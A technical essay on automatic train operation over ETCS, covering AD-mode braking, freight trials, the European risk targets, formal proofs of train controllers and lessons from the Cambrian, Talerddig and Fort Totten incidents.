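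AD mode removes these obstacles. In target speed monitoring, ETCS no longer commands the service brake when the train passes the service brake intervention limit, so the emergency brake is the only brake it still commands automatically as the train approaches a target. ETCS can still command the service brake in ceiling speed monitoring, where ATO has to respect the permitted speed anyway. Throughout AD mode, ETCS also silences the information, overspeed and warning sounds that come from speed and distance monitoring.

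The change lets ATO stop the example train 42 metres closer to the supervised location than the driver could. It also keeps ATO engaged. SUBSET-125 allows automatic driving only while ETCS is not commanding full service braking, so without the suppression, such a command could end automatic driving during an ordinary approach to a signal. Silencing the sounds is also reasonable, because a driver would soon learn to ignore a warning that sounded at almost every stop.

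If ATO brakes too late in AD mode, ETCS no longer makes a gentler correction first, but applies the emergency brake when the train reaches the EBI. The driver also loses the audible warning, and one who isn't watching the display may notice nothing before the emergency brake applies. How often emergency stops occur therefore depends heavily on how well the manufacturer's software predicts the EBI and controls the brakes.

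### How ATO returns control to the driver

ATO may never command the emergency brake. The strongest braking it can request is the full service brake, which it uses if it can no longer drive and the driver does not take over.

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| The driver moves the lever to the brake position or presses the disengage button | ATO stops driving at once |
| ATO loses a condition for driving, for example because it enters a zone where ATO may not drive | A warning sounds and ATO applies no traction for 5 seconds, then applies the full service brake until the driver takes over or the train stops |
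| ETCS commands the emergency brake or leaves AD mode | ATO stops driving at once |
| ATO detects a fault that prevents it from working | A warning sounds for 5 seconds and the driver follows the railway's procedure |

During the 5 seconds in the second row, ATO continues to follow its last speed profile, including any braking. A train at 160 km/h would cover about 220 metres in that time. If the missing condition returns within the 5 seconds, ATO resumes driving without driver action. If the driver moves the lever to apply traction, ATO stays engaged, ignores the command and requests a warning sound until the lever returns to neutral.

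EUG's scenarios and SUBSET-125 differ on faults in ATO itself. In EUG's scenarios, the on-board unit starts braking after a reaction time and continues until the driver acknowledges the failure. In SUBSET-125, ATO gives no braking commands in its failure state, and the system relies on the driver. The second approach is more realistic for a serious fault, since a broken unit may be unable to request braking. Once ETCS has left AD mode, its usual sounds and service brake commands are available again.

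### The ARCC freight trials

Freight trains are a hard test for ATO because their weight and brakes vary widely. *Documentation and evaluation of GoA2 freight demonstrator test results* (Köstlbacher, Jacob and Kahl, 2021) describes trials by the Automated Rail Cargo Consortium (ARCC), part of a European research programme. The test train had one locomotive and 14 wagons of gravel, weighed 1,274 tonnes and was 240 metres long. It ran between Sion and Sierre in Switzerland, on a line with ETCS Level 2 and regular passenger traffic. Four manufacturers, Alstom, AŽD Praha, Hitachi and Siemens, each supplied an ATO unit.

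All four units could exchange data with the same locomotive and trackside equipment once the engineers had solved some initial problems. Driving the train was harder, and over the whole test phase the test drivers intervened 110 times and ETCS commanded the emergency brake seven times. The team dropped a planned test in which ATO would deliberately violate the braking curve, because they feared disrupting other trains, but ATO then violated the curve unintentionally.

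Not all of the drivers' 110 interventions were near-accidents, because drivers stepped in to prevent breaches of operating rules and disruption to other traffic as well as to protect the train. They sometimes intervened because ATO used more electrodynamic braking, in which the locomotive's motors act as generators, than the rules allow. Too much of this braking can cause a derailment when the locomotive brakes alone on points.

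Other faults came from the way a long train with air brakes behaves. Wagons move against each other like weights joined by springs, and each manufacturer had to adjust its speed control to the train during the trials. One unit applied traction in short bursts, which gave a sawtooth speed curve even with the locomotive alone. None of the four units could start properly uphill, and the train rolled backwards. ATO also could not detect whether the brakes on every wagon had released, so the team made it wait 30 seconds before applying traction. Pulling away too soon can drag a braked wheel along the rail and wear a flat spot on the wheel. ATO sometimes stopped too far short of an end of authority and then accelerated towards it again.

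Stopping accuracy was also poor. The team compared ATO with the locomotive's older automatic speed control, which holds a speed that the driver selects.

| Test | Average stopping error (m) | Standard deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|
| ATO, locomotive alone | 26 | 49 |
| ATO, full train | 46 | 110 |
| Older speed control, full train | 20 | 5 |

The standard deviation matters more than the average, because engineers can correct a constant 20-metre error by moving the target, but they cannot do this for an error that varies by 110 metres. A train with that much variation would have to aim far short of an end of authority, and the 14 metres in the passenger example would be no use to it. The comparison is not quite fair, because the older system has no information about where the timetable requires a stop and so depends on the driver's judgement. Even so, it shows that a heavy freight train can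 stop much more consistently than it did under ATO.

The seven emergency brakes are weak evidence about AD mode in its current form. The trials tested prototypes and used specifications frozen in August 2018, and the totals include runs in which the manufacturers were still tuning their software. The locomotive's ETCS equipment predated ATO, so Siemens had to build an adapter to supply the data.

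The 2023 version of SUBSET-125 addresses several of these problems. It recommends brake release times of 25 to 120 seconds for freight trains with ordinary air brakes, and a procedure for uphill starts in which ATO applies traction while the brakes are still releasing. For locomotive-hauled trains, it recommends limits on electrodynamic braking force, from 150 kN at up to 30 km/h to 260 kN above 60 km/h. The segment profile can now also mark areas with a lower limit, which ATO must take into account. The specification still includes automatic restarts at signals, although some manufacturers in the trials required the driver to press the button again. Köstlbacher and colleagues considered this safer because the train could not move off without the driver noticing.

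The trials also relied on experienced, specially trained drivers who were expecting trouble. An ordinary driver may respond more slowly. Köstlbacher and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp in which drivers on a two-hour trip took longer to react to an event requiring immediate braking when speed control was automatic than when they drove manually.

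## Why may the driving function go without a safety rating?

In the ARCC trials, ETCS commanded the emergency brake seven times while prototype ATO units were driving. A finished product should do better, but the specifications do not require its manufacturer to prove how rarely it makes a dangerous error. For speed and distance, the case for this has five premises:

1. An ATO error in controlling speed or distance can cause an accident only by taking the train past a limit that ETCS supervises.
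2. ETCS brakes the train in time, whatever ATO commands.
3. ETCS fails to do so rarely enough to meet the European target for catastrophic accidents on its own.
4. ATO cannot make ETCS fail.
5. European law accepts a less demanding target for a function if a barrier outside it keeps the level of safety the same.

ATO can therefore control speed and distance without a safety integrity level of its own. This argument does not cover accidents that can happen within the limits, such as a passenger falling out of a door that opens on the wrong side.

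### The European risk targets

Under EU law, whoever proposes a significant change to the railway must show that its risks are acceptable. The proposer can follow an established code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. For explicit estimates, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* sets two design targets for electronic systems.

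| Most credible result of a failure | Typical consequences | Highest failure rate per operating hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic accident | Many people affected, several deaths | 10⁻⁹ |
| Critical accident | Very few people affected, at least one death | 10⁻⁷ |

The targets apply only to failures that can lead to such an accident "directly", meaning without any further failure. On a line with no train protection, a faulty ATO could take a crowded train into a sharp curve at full speed. Several people could die, so ATO would have to meet the 10⁻⁹ target, at the strict end of SIL 4. With ETCS in place, the same fault causes a derailment only if ETCS fails too. The regulation then permits a less demanding target if the proposer can show that barriers keep the railway equally safe. A barrier may be technical, operational or organisational, but it must lie outside the system under assessment.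 The European Union Agency for Railways' *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment* explains that an assessment body checks the proposer's work.

This kind of reasoning is older than ATO over ETCS. *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems* (Jovicic, 2017) includes an example about the master controller, the lever a driver uses to command traction and braking. ATO takes over the functions of both the lever and the driver. The example uses an event tree, a diagram of what may follow a failure, to derive a requirement for the lever from the target for transmitting those commands.

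Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025), in *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, applied the rules to ATO for GoA3 and GoA4. They treated the ETCS specifications as a code of practice that "completely and independently" controls two hazards, excessive speed and running past the movement authority. They found that the ATO function that determines the maximum authorised speed has no impact on safety and needs no target, provided the data entered into ETCS are correct. They set targets for several other ATO functions because ETCS does not control every hazard those functions can cause.

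### How ETCS caps the accident rate

Let r be the rate at which ETCS fails dangerously, which here means that it can no longer command the brakes when it should. An ATO error can cause an overspeed accident only while ETCS is in this state. Each ETCS failure can lead to at most one accident, because the train would then be out of service. Over any long period there cannot be more overspeed accidents than dangerous ETCS failures, so

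accident rate ≤ r

This bound does not depend on how often ATO makes errors. It would be the same even if ATO commanded a speed above the limit every minute.

The actual rate is usually lower, because staff may discover the ETCS failure before ATO makes an error. Suppose that a check every T hours finds any such failure. A failure then lasts T/2 hours on average before someone notices it. If ATO makes d dangerous errors per hour, and errors are rare compared with checks, then

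accident rate ≈ r × d × T/2

Foreste and colleagues likewise base the credit for a technical barrier on its failure rate and the interval between inspections.

If ATO makes one error per 1,000 hours, ETCS fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and a check takes place every 24 hours, the formula gives 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ × 12 = 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ accidents per hour. A fleet of a thousand trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would average one such accident in nearly 17,000 years. Without ETCS, potentially catastrophic ATO errors would occur at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, a million times the European target.

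For frequent errors that occur at random, the approximation no longer holds and the full formula is

accident rate = r × [1 − (1 − e^(−dT)) / (dT)]

| ATO errors | Overspeed accidents per hour, at most |
|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One per 100 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One per 10 hours | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One per hour | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Ten per hour | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

From the top row to the bottom, ATO becomes 10,000 times less reliable, while the accident rate rises about eightyfold and levels off at r. The accident rate meets the European target in every row.

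This works only because r is so small. If the protection system failed dangerously 10⁻⁵ times per hour, ATO could make at most one error in about 120,000 hours to keep the accident rate within 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is a SIL 1 requirement, so the driving function would then need its own safety rating.

### Does ETCS depend on ATO?

ATO depends on ETCS for its position, speed and brake models. The ERTMS Users Group's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Principles* (2023) also requires staff to enter data for ATO only once, for distribution to every system that needs them. A single ETCS failure can therefore cause an error that ETCS should catch. If ETCS measured 140 km/h on a train running at 160 km/h, ATO would use the same wrong figure and drive 20 km/h too fast, and ETCS would not intervene.

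This undermines the figure of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, which assumes only a 1.2 per cent chance that ATO makes an error before staff discover the ETCS failure. After a failure in speed measurement, the chance could be close to 100 per cent, and the accident rate from such failures would approach the rate of the failures. The bound r still holds because it assumes that every dangerous ETCS failure ends in an accident. A safety case should therefore rely on r and treat the lower figure as extra margin that applies only to some failures, such as a fault in the circuit that commands the brakes.

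The bound would no longer hold if ATO could make ETCS fail. ATO has little opportunity to do so, since it sends ETCS few messages and none of them changes the supervised limits. ERA's SUBSET-125 also requires ETCS to ignore any packet with an unknown number, an outdated timestamp, an undefined value or the wrong length or checksum. If ATO reports a failure or its packets stop arriving, ETCS stops communicating with it for ten seconds. ATO can ask the driver for its own data only after the driver has validated the train data for ETCS.

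A packet that passes all these checks could still be wrong. Its most serious effect on speed supervision would be to keep ETCS in AD mode after ATO has stopped driving. The driver would then be in control without the usual warning sounds or service brake intervention, though the emergency brake would still act at the EBI. SUBSET-125 requires ATO to confirm that ETCS has left AD mode before requesting the mode again, which is meant to prevent this. But ATO has no safety rating, so the safety argument can't depend on that check and must rely on the emergency brake alone.

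Shared hardware could create a less visible connection between ATO and ETCS. The standard design has separate units for each, but the ERTMS Users Group allows other designs, especially for adding ATO to existing trains, so a manufacturer might run both programs on one computer. A complete crash would probably be harmless, because protection equipment normally has to send a continuous signal to keep the emergency brake released. An ATO fault is more dangerous if it leaves ETCS running but overwrites its memory or takes up so much processor time that ETCS calculates the limit too late. Railway software standards therefore apply the highest integrity level to all the software on a shared computer, unless the developers can show that the less critical part cannot disturb the rest. An unrated ATO can share a computer with ETCS, but the separation between the programs then needs SIL 4 evidence.

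Wrong input data are harder to deal with, because both systems can fail to protect the train while working as designed. If someone enters too high a brake percentage for a freight train, ETCS sets the EBI too late, and ATO predicts the same late EBI and plans its braking around it. Foreste and colleagues therefore made correct data a condition. The same mistake is dangerous under manual driving, but a driver who brakes early out of habit may leave enough room to stop, whereas ATO may use that room to save time. The value of r does not include such mistakes, so the railway has to control them through its procedures for entering and checking data.

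### Conditions for the train and the track

The Commission's regulation requires the proposer to record the conditions under which a system is safe to integrate and to pass them on to whoever must meet them. SUBSET-125 calls such conditions "exported constraints". Three of these constraints directly support the argument about speed and distance.

| Constraint | Who must meet it | What could happen otherwise |
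|---|---|---|
| Brake commands from the driver or an on-board safety system take precedence over ATO commands | Whoever installs ATO in the train | ATO could weaken or cancel braking that ETCS commands |
| ATO cannot apply traction while the emergency brake is on | Whoever installs ATO in the train | The motors could work against the brakes |
| The track data for ATO and ETCS are consistent | Infrastructure manager | ATO could plan speeds that ETCS does not allow |

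The constraint on traction matters because the braking curves assume that traction stops shortly after the emergency brake command. The example train from the earlier sections needs 1,411 metres to stop from 160 km/h at 0.7 m/s². If its motors kept driving the train and reduced the deceleration by 0.3 m/s², it would need about 2,470 metres, and ETCS would have intervened much too late. The train's circuits must cut traction even if ATO keeps requesting it, so they need a high integrity level, although ATO itself has none.

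Consistency between the ATO and ETCS track data does more to prevent unnecessary braking than to prevent accidents. If only the ATO data contain too high a speed limit, ETCS still enforces the correct one. But a surveyor's mistake that ends up in both sets of data endangers the train even though the data are consistent. The infrastructure manager therefore also has to make sure that the ETCS data are correct. Comparing them with the ATO data helps only if the two sets come from separate sources.

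SUBSET-125 exports some constraints unrelated to speed. For instance, the driver's door commands must always override those from ATO, and the control centre must synchronise its clock with an external time source.

### What if ATO keeps triggering the emergency brake?

The bound assumes that the train stops in time whenever ETCS commands it to. In reality the brakes can fall short, and an unreliable ATO gives them more opportunities to do so. If p is the probability that an emergency stop takes longer than ETCS has calculated, then

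rate of such stops = d × p

This rate has no ceiling such as r, so if ATO makes ten times as many errors, the rate rises tenfold. On dry rails, p depends on the confidence level the infrastructure manager has chosen for the brakes. The table compares the strictest level with a much lower one.

| ATO errors | Stops that are too long per hour, if 1 in 10⁹ falls short | Stops that are too long per hour, if 1 in 10⁴ falls short |
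|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁷ |
| One per 10 hours | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ |

A train that overruns by a few metres will often stop in the overlap or on empty track, so accident rates would be lower than these figures. But the figures in the right-hand column are so far above 10⁻⁹ that ATO's reliability still matters. Slippery rails can both cause ATO to misjudge its braking and weaken the emergency brake. The two problems therefore tend to occur together, and multiplying their average rates underestimates how often both happen.

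The objection is therefore correct, and ATO needs a limit on how often it triggers the emergency brake, but that limit need not be a safety integrity level. If one emergency stop in a million ran too long, one ATO error per 1,000 hours would keep the rate of such stops at 10⁻⁹ per hour. A railway can easily check ATO's error rate. At one error per 1,000 hours, twenty trains each running 5,000 hours a year would make about a hundred emergency stops annually, and their recorders would show every one.

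Existing requirements allow such a limit. EUG expects railways to specify the reliability, stopping accuracy and reaction times of ATO for each application, and requires ATO to meet the reliability, availability and maintainability provisions of the standard EN 50126. Human drivers are a useful comparison because they have no safety integrity level either, and ETCS was designed to catch their errors. If ATO triggers the emergency brake less often than drivers do on the same line under similar rail conditions, this part of the risk should fall.

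### What Basic Integrity still requires

The Commission's regulation also requires developers to control design and software faults with processes that match the function's target. A function behind a strong barrier has a less demanding target, so its development rules are less demanding too, and most of the savings come from these lighter rules. Foreste and colleagues describe Basic Integrity as the least expensive level.

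Developers of software without a safety rating must still follow EN 50716, the current software standard. They must plan the work, specify what the software should do, document its structure and test it against the specification. They must also track versions and consider the effects of a change before releasing it. The rules on methods and independent review are much looser than at SIL 4.

These duties should catch many ordinary mistakes, including some that would otherwise lead to emergency stops. But they do not establish a failure rate, so a safety case cannot count a well-tested ATO as a second barrier alongside ETCS.

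### Why the railways wanted ATO to stay separate

Operators also had a practical reason for keeping safety functions out of ATO. CER's *Operators' requirements for ATO development* (2016), a position paper from the Community of European Railway and Infrastructure Companies, called for ATO to develop in parallel with ETCS without changing the protection functions. ETCS was already slow and expensive to introduce. The operators did not want ATO to affect the certificates of ETCS equipment, reopen its safety demonstration or disrupt the authorisation of trains. They also wanted ATO units from different manufacturers to be interchangeable.

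An unrated ATO suits these aims well. If the driving software in the ARCC trials had been rated SIL 4, every change to the freight train's behaviour would have needed a far more demanding assessment before use in service. Because the safety functions are in ETCS, a manufacturer can improve the driving software without having to prove again that the train will brake at its limits.

The separation is less complete than CER had hoped. The operators wanted the protection functions to stay as they were in Baseline 3, but Baseline 4 added AD mode and a new interface to ETCS. A train with older ETCS equipment therefore needs an upgrade or an adapter before it can use standard ATO. CER also did not rule out safety targets for ATO, and asked ERA to involve the national safety authorities in defining "adequate safety design targets for ATO components".

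The operators want to leave ETCS unchanged, and ATO cannot take on new safety requirements. Most of these requirements will therefore fall to the train control management system (the computer network that runs equipment such as the doors), new equipment or staff.

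## What does ETCS protection guarantee, and on what assumptions?

The argument for an unrated ATO relies on ETCS to brake the train in time, with a dangerous failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. This figure covers ETCS equipment that mishandles correct information, but not wrong information or brakes that fail to slow the train as expected, both of which have put trains in danger.

### The core hazard and its rate

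UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), known as SUBSET-091, defines the "core hazard" that ETCS must prevent as "exceedance of the safe speed or distance as advised to ETCS". The words "as advised to ETCS" restrict the guarantee, because ETCS enforces limits that it receives from other systems and from people. It does not work out how fast a train can safely take a curve, or whether the track ahead is empty.

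The on-board equipment may cause the core hazard at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour, and the trackside equipment that the train passes has the same limit, for a total of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that total rate, a thousand trains each running 5,000 hours a year would experience one such failure in a hundred years. The bound on accidents in the previous section included only on-board failures, so it doubles if trackside failures are included.

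These rates apply to a one-hour reference journey of 260 km on a high-speed line or 80 km on a conventional one. If a real line differs greatly from the reference, equipment that meets every requirement may still fail to achieve the rate, and the railway has to analyse the difference. The calculation also assumes that the driver will notice some ETCS malfunctions. UNISIG assumes that a driver paying normal attention will miss a clear but not obvious malfunction one time in ten. The reaction-time study mentioned earlier suggests that a driver supervising ATO may do worse.

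The table separates equipment failures, which the rate includes, from failures of the assumptions, which it leaves out.

| Subject | Included in the rate | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Track data | Trackside ETCS transmits something other than the data it received | The data it received are wrong |
| Train data | The on-board computer alters the driver's entry | The driver enters a wrong value |
| Position | The train is outside the range of positions that ETCS has calculated | Staff install a balise in the wrong place |
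| Brakes | ETCS does not command the brakes when it should | The train slows less than ETCS has assumed |
| Occupied track | The radio block centre mishandles correct information | Train detection reports an occupied track as free |
| Radio | Interference alters a message and ETCS accepts it | An attacker with the right cryptographic keys sends a false message |

UNISIG excludes attacks because nobody can estimate how often they will happen. It also sets no numerical target for radio messages that arrive late or not at all. Under normal conditions, a lost message is harmless because the train keeps its existing movement authority. A lost message can be dangerous if the radio block centre sent it to shorten that authority, so each railway has to decide whether it needs an acknowledgement from the train or supervision of the radio link.

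### A proof that holds for any driver

Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, modelled the train, its controller and the radio block centre as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. They then used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that the train never passes the end of its movement authority faster than the speed allowed there.

Let z be the train's position, v its speed, m the end of authority and d the permitted speed there, which is zero if the train must stop. Let b be the braking that the train is guaranteed to achieve. The train can still obey its authority exactly when

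v² − d² ≤ 2b(m − z)

This is the formula behind the emergency brake deceleration curve, rearranged. The left side is how much the square of the train's speed must fall, and the right side is how much it can fall in the remaining distance. The example train therefore again needs at least 1,411 metres to stop.

While the train brakes at b, both sides of the inequality fall by 2b per metre. If the inequality is true when braking begins, it therefore remains true until the train stops or reaches the end of its authority. The remaining risk is that the train uses up its room before the controller next checks. Suppose that the controller checks at least every ε seconds and the train can accelerate at no more than A. The driver may then continue to choose the acceleration freely only if

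m − z ≥ (v² − d²) / (2b) + (A/b + 1) × (Aε²/2 + εv)

The last term covers the distance the train might travel before the next check, plus the extra braking distance for any speed it gains in that time. With a check every half second and a maximum acceleration of 0.5 m/s², the term adds 38 metres for the example train. If the condition fails, the controller brakes.

While the condition holds, the model allows the train any acceleration between −b and A. The proof covers every possible sequence of choices, whether they come from a careful person, a faulty ATO or a random number generator. The guarantee therefore requires no assumption about the driver's skill or intentions, but it does assume that the brakes obey ETCS whatever the driver or ATO commands.

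The radio block centre has to follow a rule too. If it replaces an old end of authority m₀, with permitted speed d₀, by a new one, the proof requires

d₀² − d² ≤ 2b(m − m₀)

A train that could obey the old authority can then also obey the new one. If both authorities end in a stop, the new end must not be closer than the old one. In practice, radio block centres sometimes have to shorten an authority. UNISIG recommends doing so cooperatively where possible, meaning the train accepts the shorter authority only if it can still stop in time.

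Platzer and Quesel also proved that the train remains safe if disturbances change its acceleration within known bounds. But their theorem is about a model, so it does not show that any manufacturer's ETCS software is correct. It also takes b as given, so the guarantee that the train will stop depends on whether it can really brake at b, which no proof about the controller can establish.

### Later proofs and automatic checks

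A constant braking deceleration b poorly describes a freight train with slow air brakes. *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model* (Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) proves the safety of controllers for a more realistic model from the US rail regulator. The model includes the build-up of the air brakes, slopes, curves and resistance that changes with speed. The controller has to allow for a steeper slope that the train may reach while its brakes are still building up. The principle is the same as in the 2009 proof, but the safe distance no longer follows from one short formula.

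In these proofs, people had to find the safe conditions before the software could check them. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) automates part of that search. The user describes how the system moves and which actions are available, but leaves blank the conditions for allowing each action. The algorithm fills the blanks with conditions that it can prove safe and that restrict the controller as little as possible. Such a set of conditions is called a control envelope, and it can also supervise a learned controller. In one example, a simplified ETCS train can either accelerate at A or brake at b, and the result has the same form as the formula above.

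Other researchers have looked for errors in the specification itself. *Formalization and Validation of Safety-Critical Requirements* (Cimatti, Roveri and colleagues, 2010) describes a project for the European Railway Agency that translated part of the ETCS specification from ordinary language into logic. Software then checked whether the requirements contradicted each other, whether they allowed the situations engineers wanted to allow, and whether expected properties followed from them. The logic is so expressive that no algorithm can settle every such question, so the checks sometimes end without an answer.

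A proof made in advance also has to cover every train weight and speed restriction that may occur. Bu, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Online Verification of Control Parameter Calculations in Communication Based Train Control System*, proposed avoiding this by checking only the next few seconds of operation, using current data. The check had to finish within 500 milliseconds in the Chinese metro system they studied, before new data replaced the old. This would catch some calculation errors, but a check based on a wrong speed limit would still give a wrong answer.

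### Does the train receive the right track data?

The Cambrian lines in Wales, Britain's pilot installation of ETCS Level 2, have used in-cab displays in place of lineside signals since 2011. Drivers control the trains without ATO. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) report *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), four trains ran without receiving the line's temporary speed restrictions on the morning of 20 October 2017, though no accident occurred. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where a restriction of 30 km/h was meant to give people enough warning. Someone who can see a train 100 metres away has 12 seconds to get clear at 30 km/h, but only 4.5 seconds at 80 km/h.

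A signalling computer had restarted automatically the evening before and failed to load the speed restrictions. Network Rail's summary, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, adds that a screen wrongly showed them as loaded. Signallers who checked it would therefore have found nothing wrong. According to RAIB's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), the failure was discovered when a driver noticed that the cab display did not reflect the restrictions and told the signaller.

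The on-board equipment enforced the limits it had received, so by UNISIG's definition it did not fail. The trackside is harder to classify. UNISIG treats the preparation of temporary speed restrictions as external to ETCS, but counts a failure to pass on data that trackside ETCS has received as an ETCS failure. It lets each supplier define where the trackside equipment begins, so the same computer fault could count against the tolerable rate on one installation and not on another.

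An ATO train might have slowed for the crossing anyway, because its journey profile lists temporary restrictions separately. This would have helped only if the restart had not also affected the source of the profile, and a safety case could not have relied on it.

### Checking track data with the B language

A more serious overspeed occurred in France in 2019, also under ETCS Level 2, when a high-speed train passed through a turnout at La Milesse at 165 km/h, although the limit was 100 km/h. The French accident investigators recommended that assessors of ETCS data validation explicitly consider testing and formal proof tools. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes one attempt to apply such tools to main-line data. Lecomte and Germain work for CLEARSY, a French company that already does similar checks for metros.

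The software reads track data from an ETCS simulator and checks it against rules written in B, a mathematical language based on sets and logic. A typical rule requires two balises in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart. A solver examines every relevant pair of balises and reports any that break the rule. It separately reports any rule that applies to nothing in the data, so that an untested rule is not mistaken for one that passed. The language model Claude drafted the rules and much of the conversion software. The solver and human reviewers check its work.

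Lecomte and Germain extracted 147 rules from four ETCS specifications. Their track model contains enough information to check 43 of them, and they had written 22 by the time of the paper. The other 104 need information such as the exact bits of a balise message or the behaviour of the on-board computer. They also wrote 60 rules from engineering practice.

| Data | Rules applied | Passed | Violated | Nothing to check |
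|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station with deliberate errors | 42 | 28 | 7 | 7 |
| Single-track Level 1 line | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All seven violations matched errors the team had planted. The second database was small, with three signals and six balises. Both databases came from CLEARSY's own demonstration and test material, so the work has not yet found an unknown error in a real railway's data. But it does show that the solver can find known types of error quickly, since the full run on the station took about five minutes.

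Such rules are best at finding inconsistencies, like a balise placed beyond the end of its track or a speed limit that is not a positive number. They cannot detect a wrong but plausible value, such as a surveyor's mistake in a speed limit. Checking the stored data would not have prevented the Cambrian failure either, because the restrictions were lost later, during the restart.

### Does ETCS have the right train data?

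The braking calculation needs the train's length, maximum speed and brake performance. UNISIG calls the overall safety of ETCS "critically dependent" on these data, but sets no numerical limit on data entry errors. It requires only that the quality of the entry process be appropriate to the required level of safety.

Suppose wrong data lead ETCS to assume a safe deceleration of 0.7 m/s² for the example train, but its brakes can be relied on for only 0.5 m/s². ETCS commands the emergency brake 1,589 metres before the supervised location, and the train covers 178 metres before the brakes take full effect. At 0.5 m/s², it then needs 1,975 metres to stop but has only 1,411 metres left. It passes the supervised location at about 85 km/h, although every part of ETCS has worked as designed.

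Under UNISIG's own assumptions, drivers' data entry mistakes could be far more common than equipment failures. Its reference journey on a conventional line includes four data entries per hour, and UNISIG assumes that a driver gets a simple, trained action wrong once in a thousand times. If this figure applied to data entry, a driver would make a mistake every 250 hours, which is two million times the tolerable rate for ETCS equipment. Most of these mistakes would be harmless or caught when the driver confirms the data, but the checks would have to catch almost all the dangerous ones to bring them down to a similar rate.

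Railways can reduce the risk by storing the data for trains that never change their make-up, but this does not help with most freight trains.

### Will the rails provide enough grip?

RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026) shows how a train can leave its protection envelope while ETCS is commanding the brakes. The trains collided head-on on 21 October 2024, also on the Cambrian lines, killing one passenger and seriously injuring four other people. Drivers were again controlling both trains manually, without ATO.

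The westbound train was supposed to stop in a passing loop and let the other train go by. The table follows its approach.

| Event | Distance from the stopping point (m) | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| ETCS commands full service braking | 640 before | 91 |
| ETCS commands the emergency brake | 500 before | 80 |
| Train passes the stopping point | 0 | 54 |
| Train leaves the loop for the single line | 190 beyond | 33 |
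| Collision | 1,080 beyond | 39 |

ETCS intervened early because the train was going too fast for the 50 km/h limit at the entrance to the loop. When the emergency command came, the train needed a deceleration of about 0.49 m/s² to stop in the remaining 500 metres. On rails with good grip, it would have achieved about 0.88 m/s² and stopped in 280 metres. In the loop, it achieved between 0.29 and 0.39 m/s². The emergency brake could not increase the deceleration because on this type of train it applies the same force as full service braking.

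Beyond the loop the line descended at 1 in 56, and the rails were even more slippery. Gravity accelerates a train on such a slope by about 0.18 m/s², enough to cancel the braking. The train ran downhill for most of a kilometre with its brakes fully applied. The other train was still within its own movement authority when they collided, so its protection also depended on the first train's ability to stop.

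Sand would have improved the grip. The train's automatic sander did not work, probably because of electrical faults, and the driver did not use a separate emergency sander. Staff had tested the automatic sander by pressing a button less than two days earlier, but the test could not reveal every fault in the circuit that triggers it during braking. RAIB's simulations indicate that a working sander would have prevented the accident.

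The grip before the stopping point was low, but not unusual for October. RAIB found that the signalling design assumed normal grip, and that without sand the trains could not reliably brake as hard as the design assumed on a typical autumn morning. RAIB calls this mismatch a "possible" underlying factor. None of the companies involved appears to have recognised how much the design relied on the sanders. RAIB had recommended a review of the low-grip assumptions for ETCS in Britain as early as 2007.

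The tolerable rate for ETCS equipment directly affected the design of the Cambrian line. British standards normally called for 180 metres of clear track beyond a stopping point (the overlap), but the project received permission to provide less, on the grounds that ETCS would prevent longer overruns. At Talerddig the overlap was 81 metres. A seven-page risk assessment for the whole line cited a maximum rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for trains exceeding their permitted speed or distance. As a result, nobody assessed in detail the slope, the slippery rails or the single line beyond the loop.

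The failure rate of the ETCS equipment does not account for the brakes or the rails, so it differs from the rate at which trains overrun and cannot justify a shorter overlap on its own. A safety case needs a separate estimate of how often the train will brake less than ETCS assumes, including on the worst autumn days, when the rails are slippery.

ETCS can calculate braking with a lower deceleration when grip is poor, but the Department for Transport had agreed that the Cambrian system did not need to transmit information about poor grip. Even if it had, the default cap of 0.7 m/s² would have been about twice the deceleration the train achieved in the loop. Setting the cap low enough for such conditions would make trains brake far earlier whenever it applied. Railways therefore also rely on sand, rail cleaning and cautious driving.

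Cautious driving could have changed the outcome. In one of RAIB's simulations, the driver kept the brakes lightly applied instead of releasing them for a few seconds before the loop. Even without sand, the train stopped about 30 metres beyond its stopping point, inside the overlap. An ATO that brakes as late as ETCS allows would lose this margin, so a railway that introduces it needs reliable information about slippery rails or a more cautious braking setting for autumn.

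### Does train detection find every train?

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train driven by ATO ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train. The line did not have ETCS, but its metro control system had separate protection and driving functions.

The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the accident to a track circuit. A track circuit sends an electrical signal along the rails to a receiver. When a train enters, its wheels connect the two rails and the receiver loses the signal, so the system treats the track as occupied. At Fort Totten, faulty electronics sent the receiver a stray signal that resembled the real one. The circuit therefore reported the track clear while a train was standing on it, and the protection system allowed the following train to approach at normal speed. The operator applied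 the emergency brake too late to prevent the accident.

The protection on board the following train enforced the speed it had received. A more reliable ATO would have made no difference, because ATO was driving within the permitted speed. The metro operator had developed a better test for this kind of fault after two near-collisions in 2005, but had not made it part of routine maintenance.

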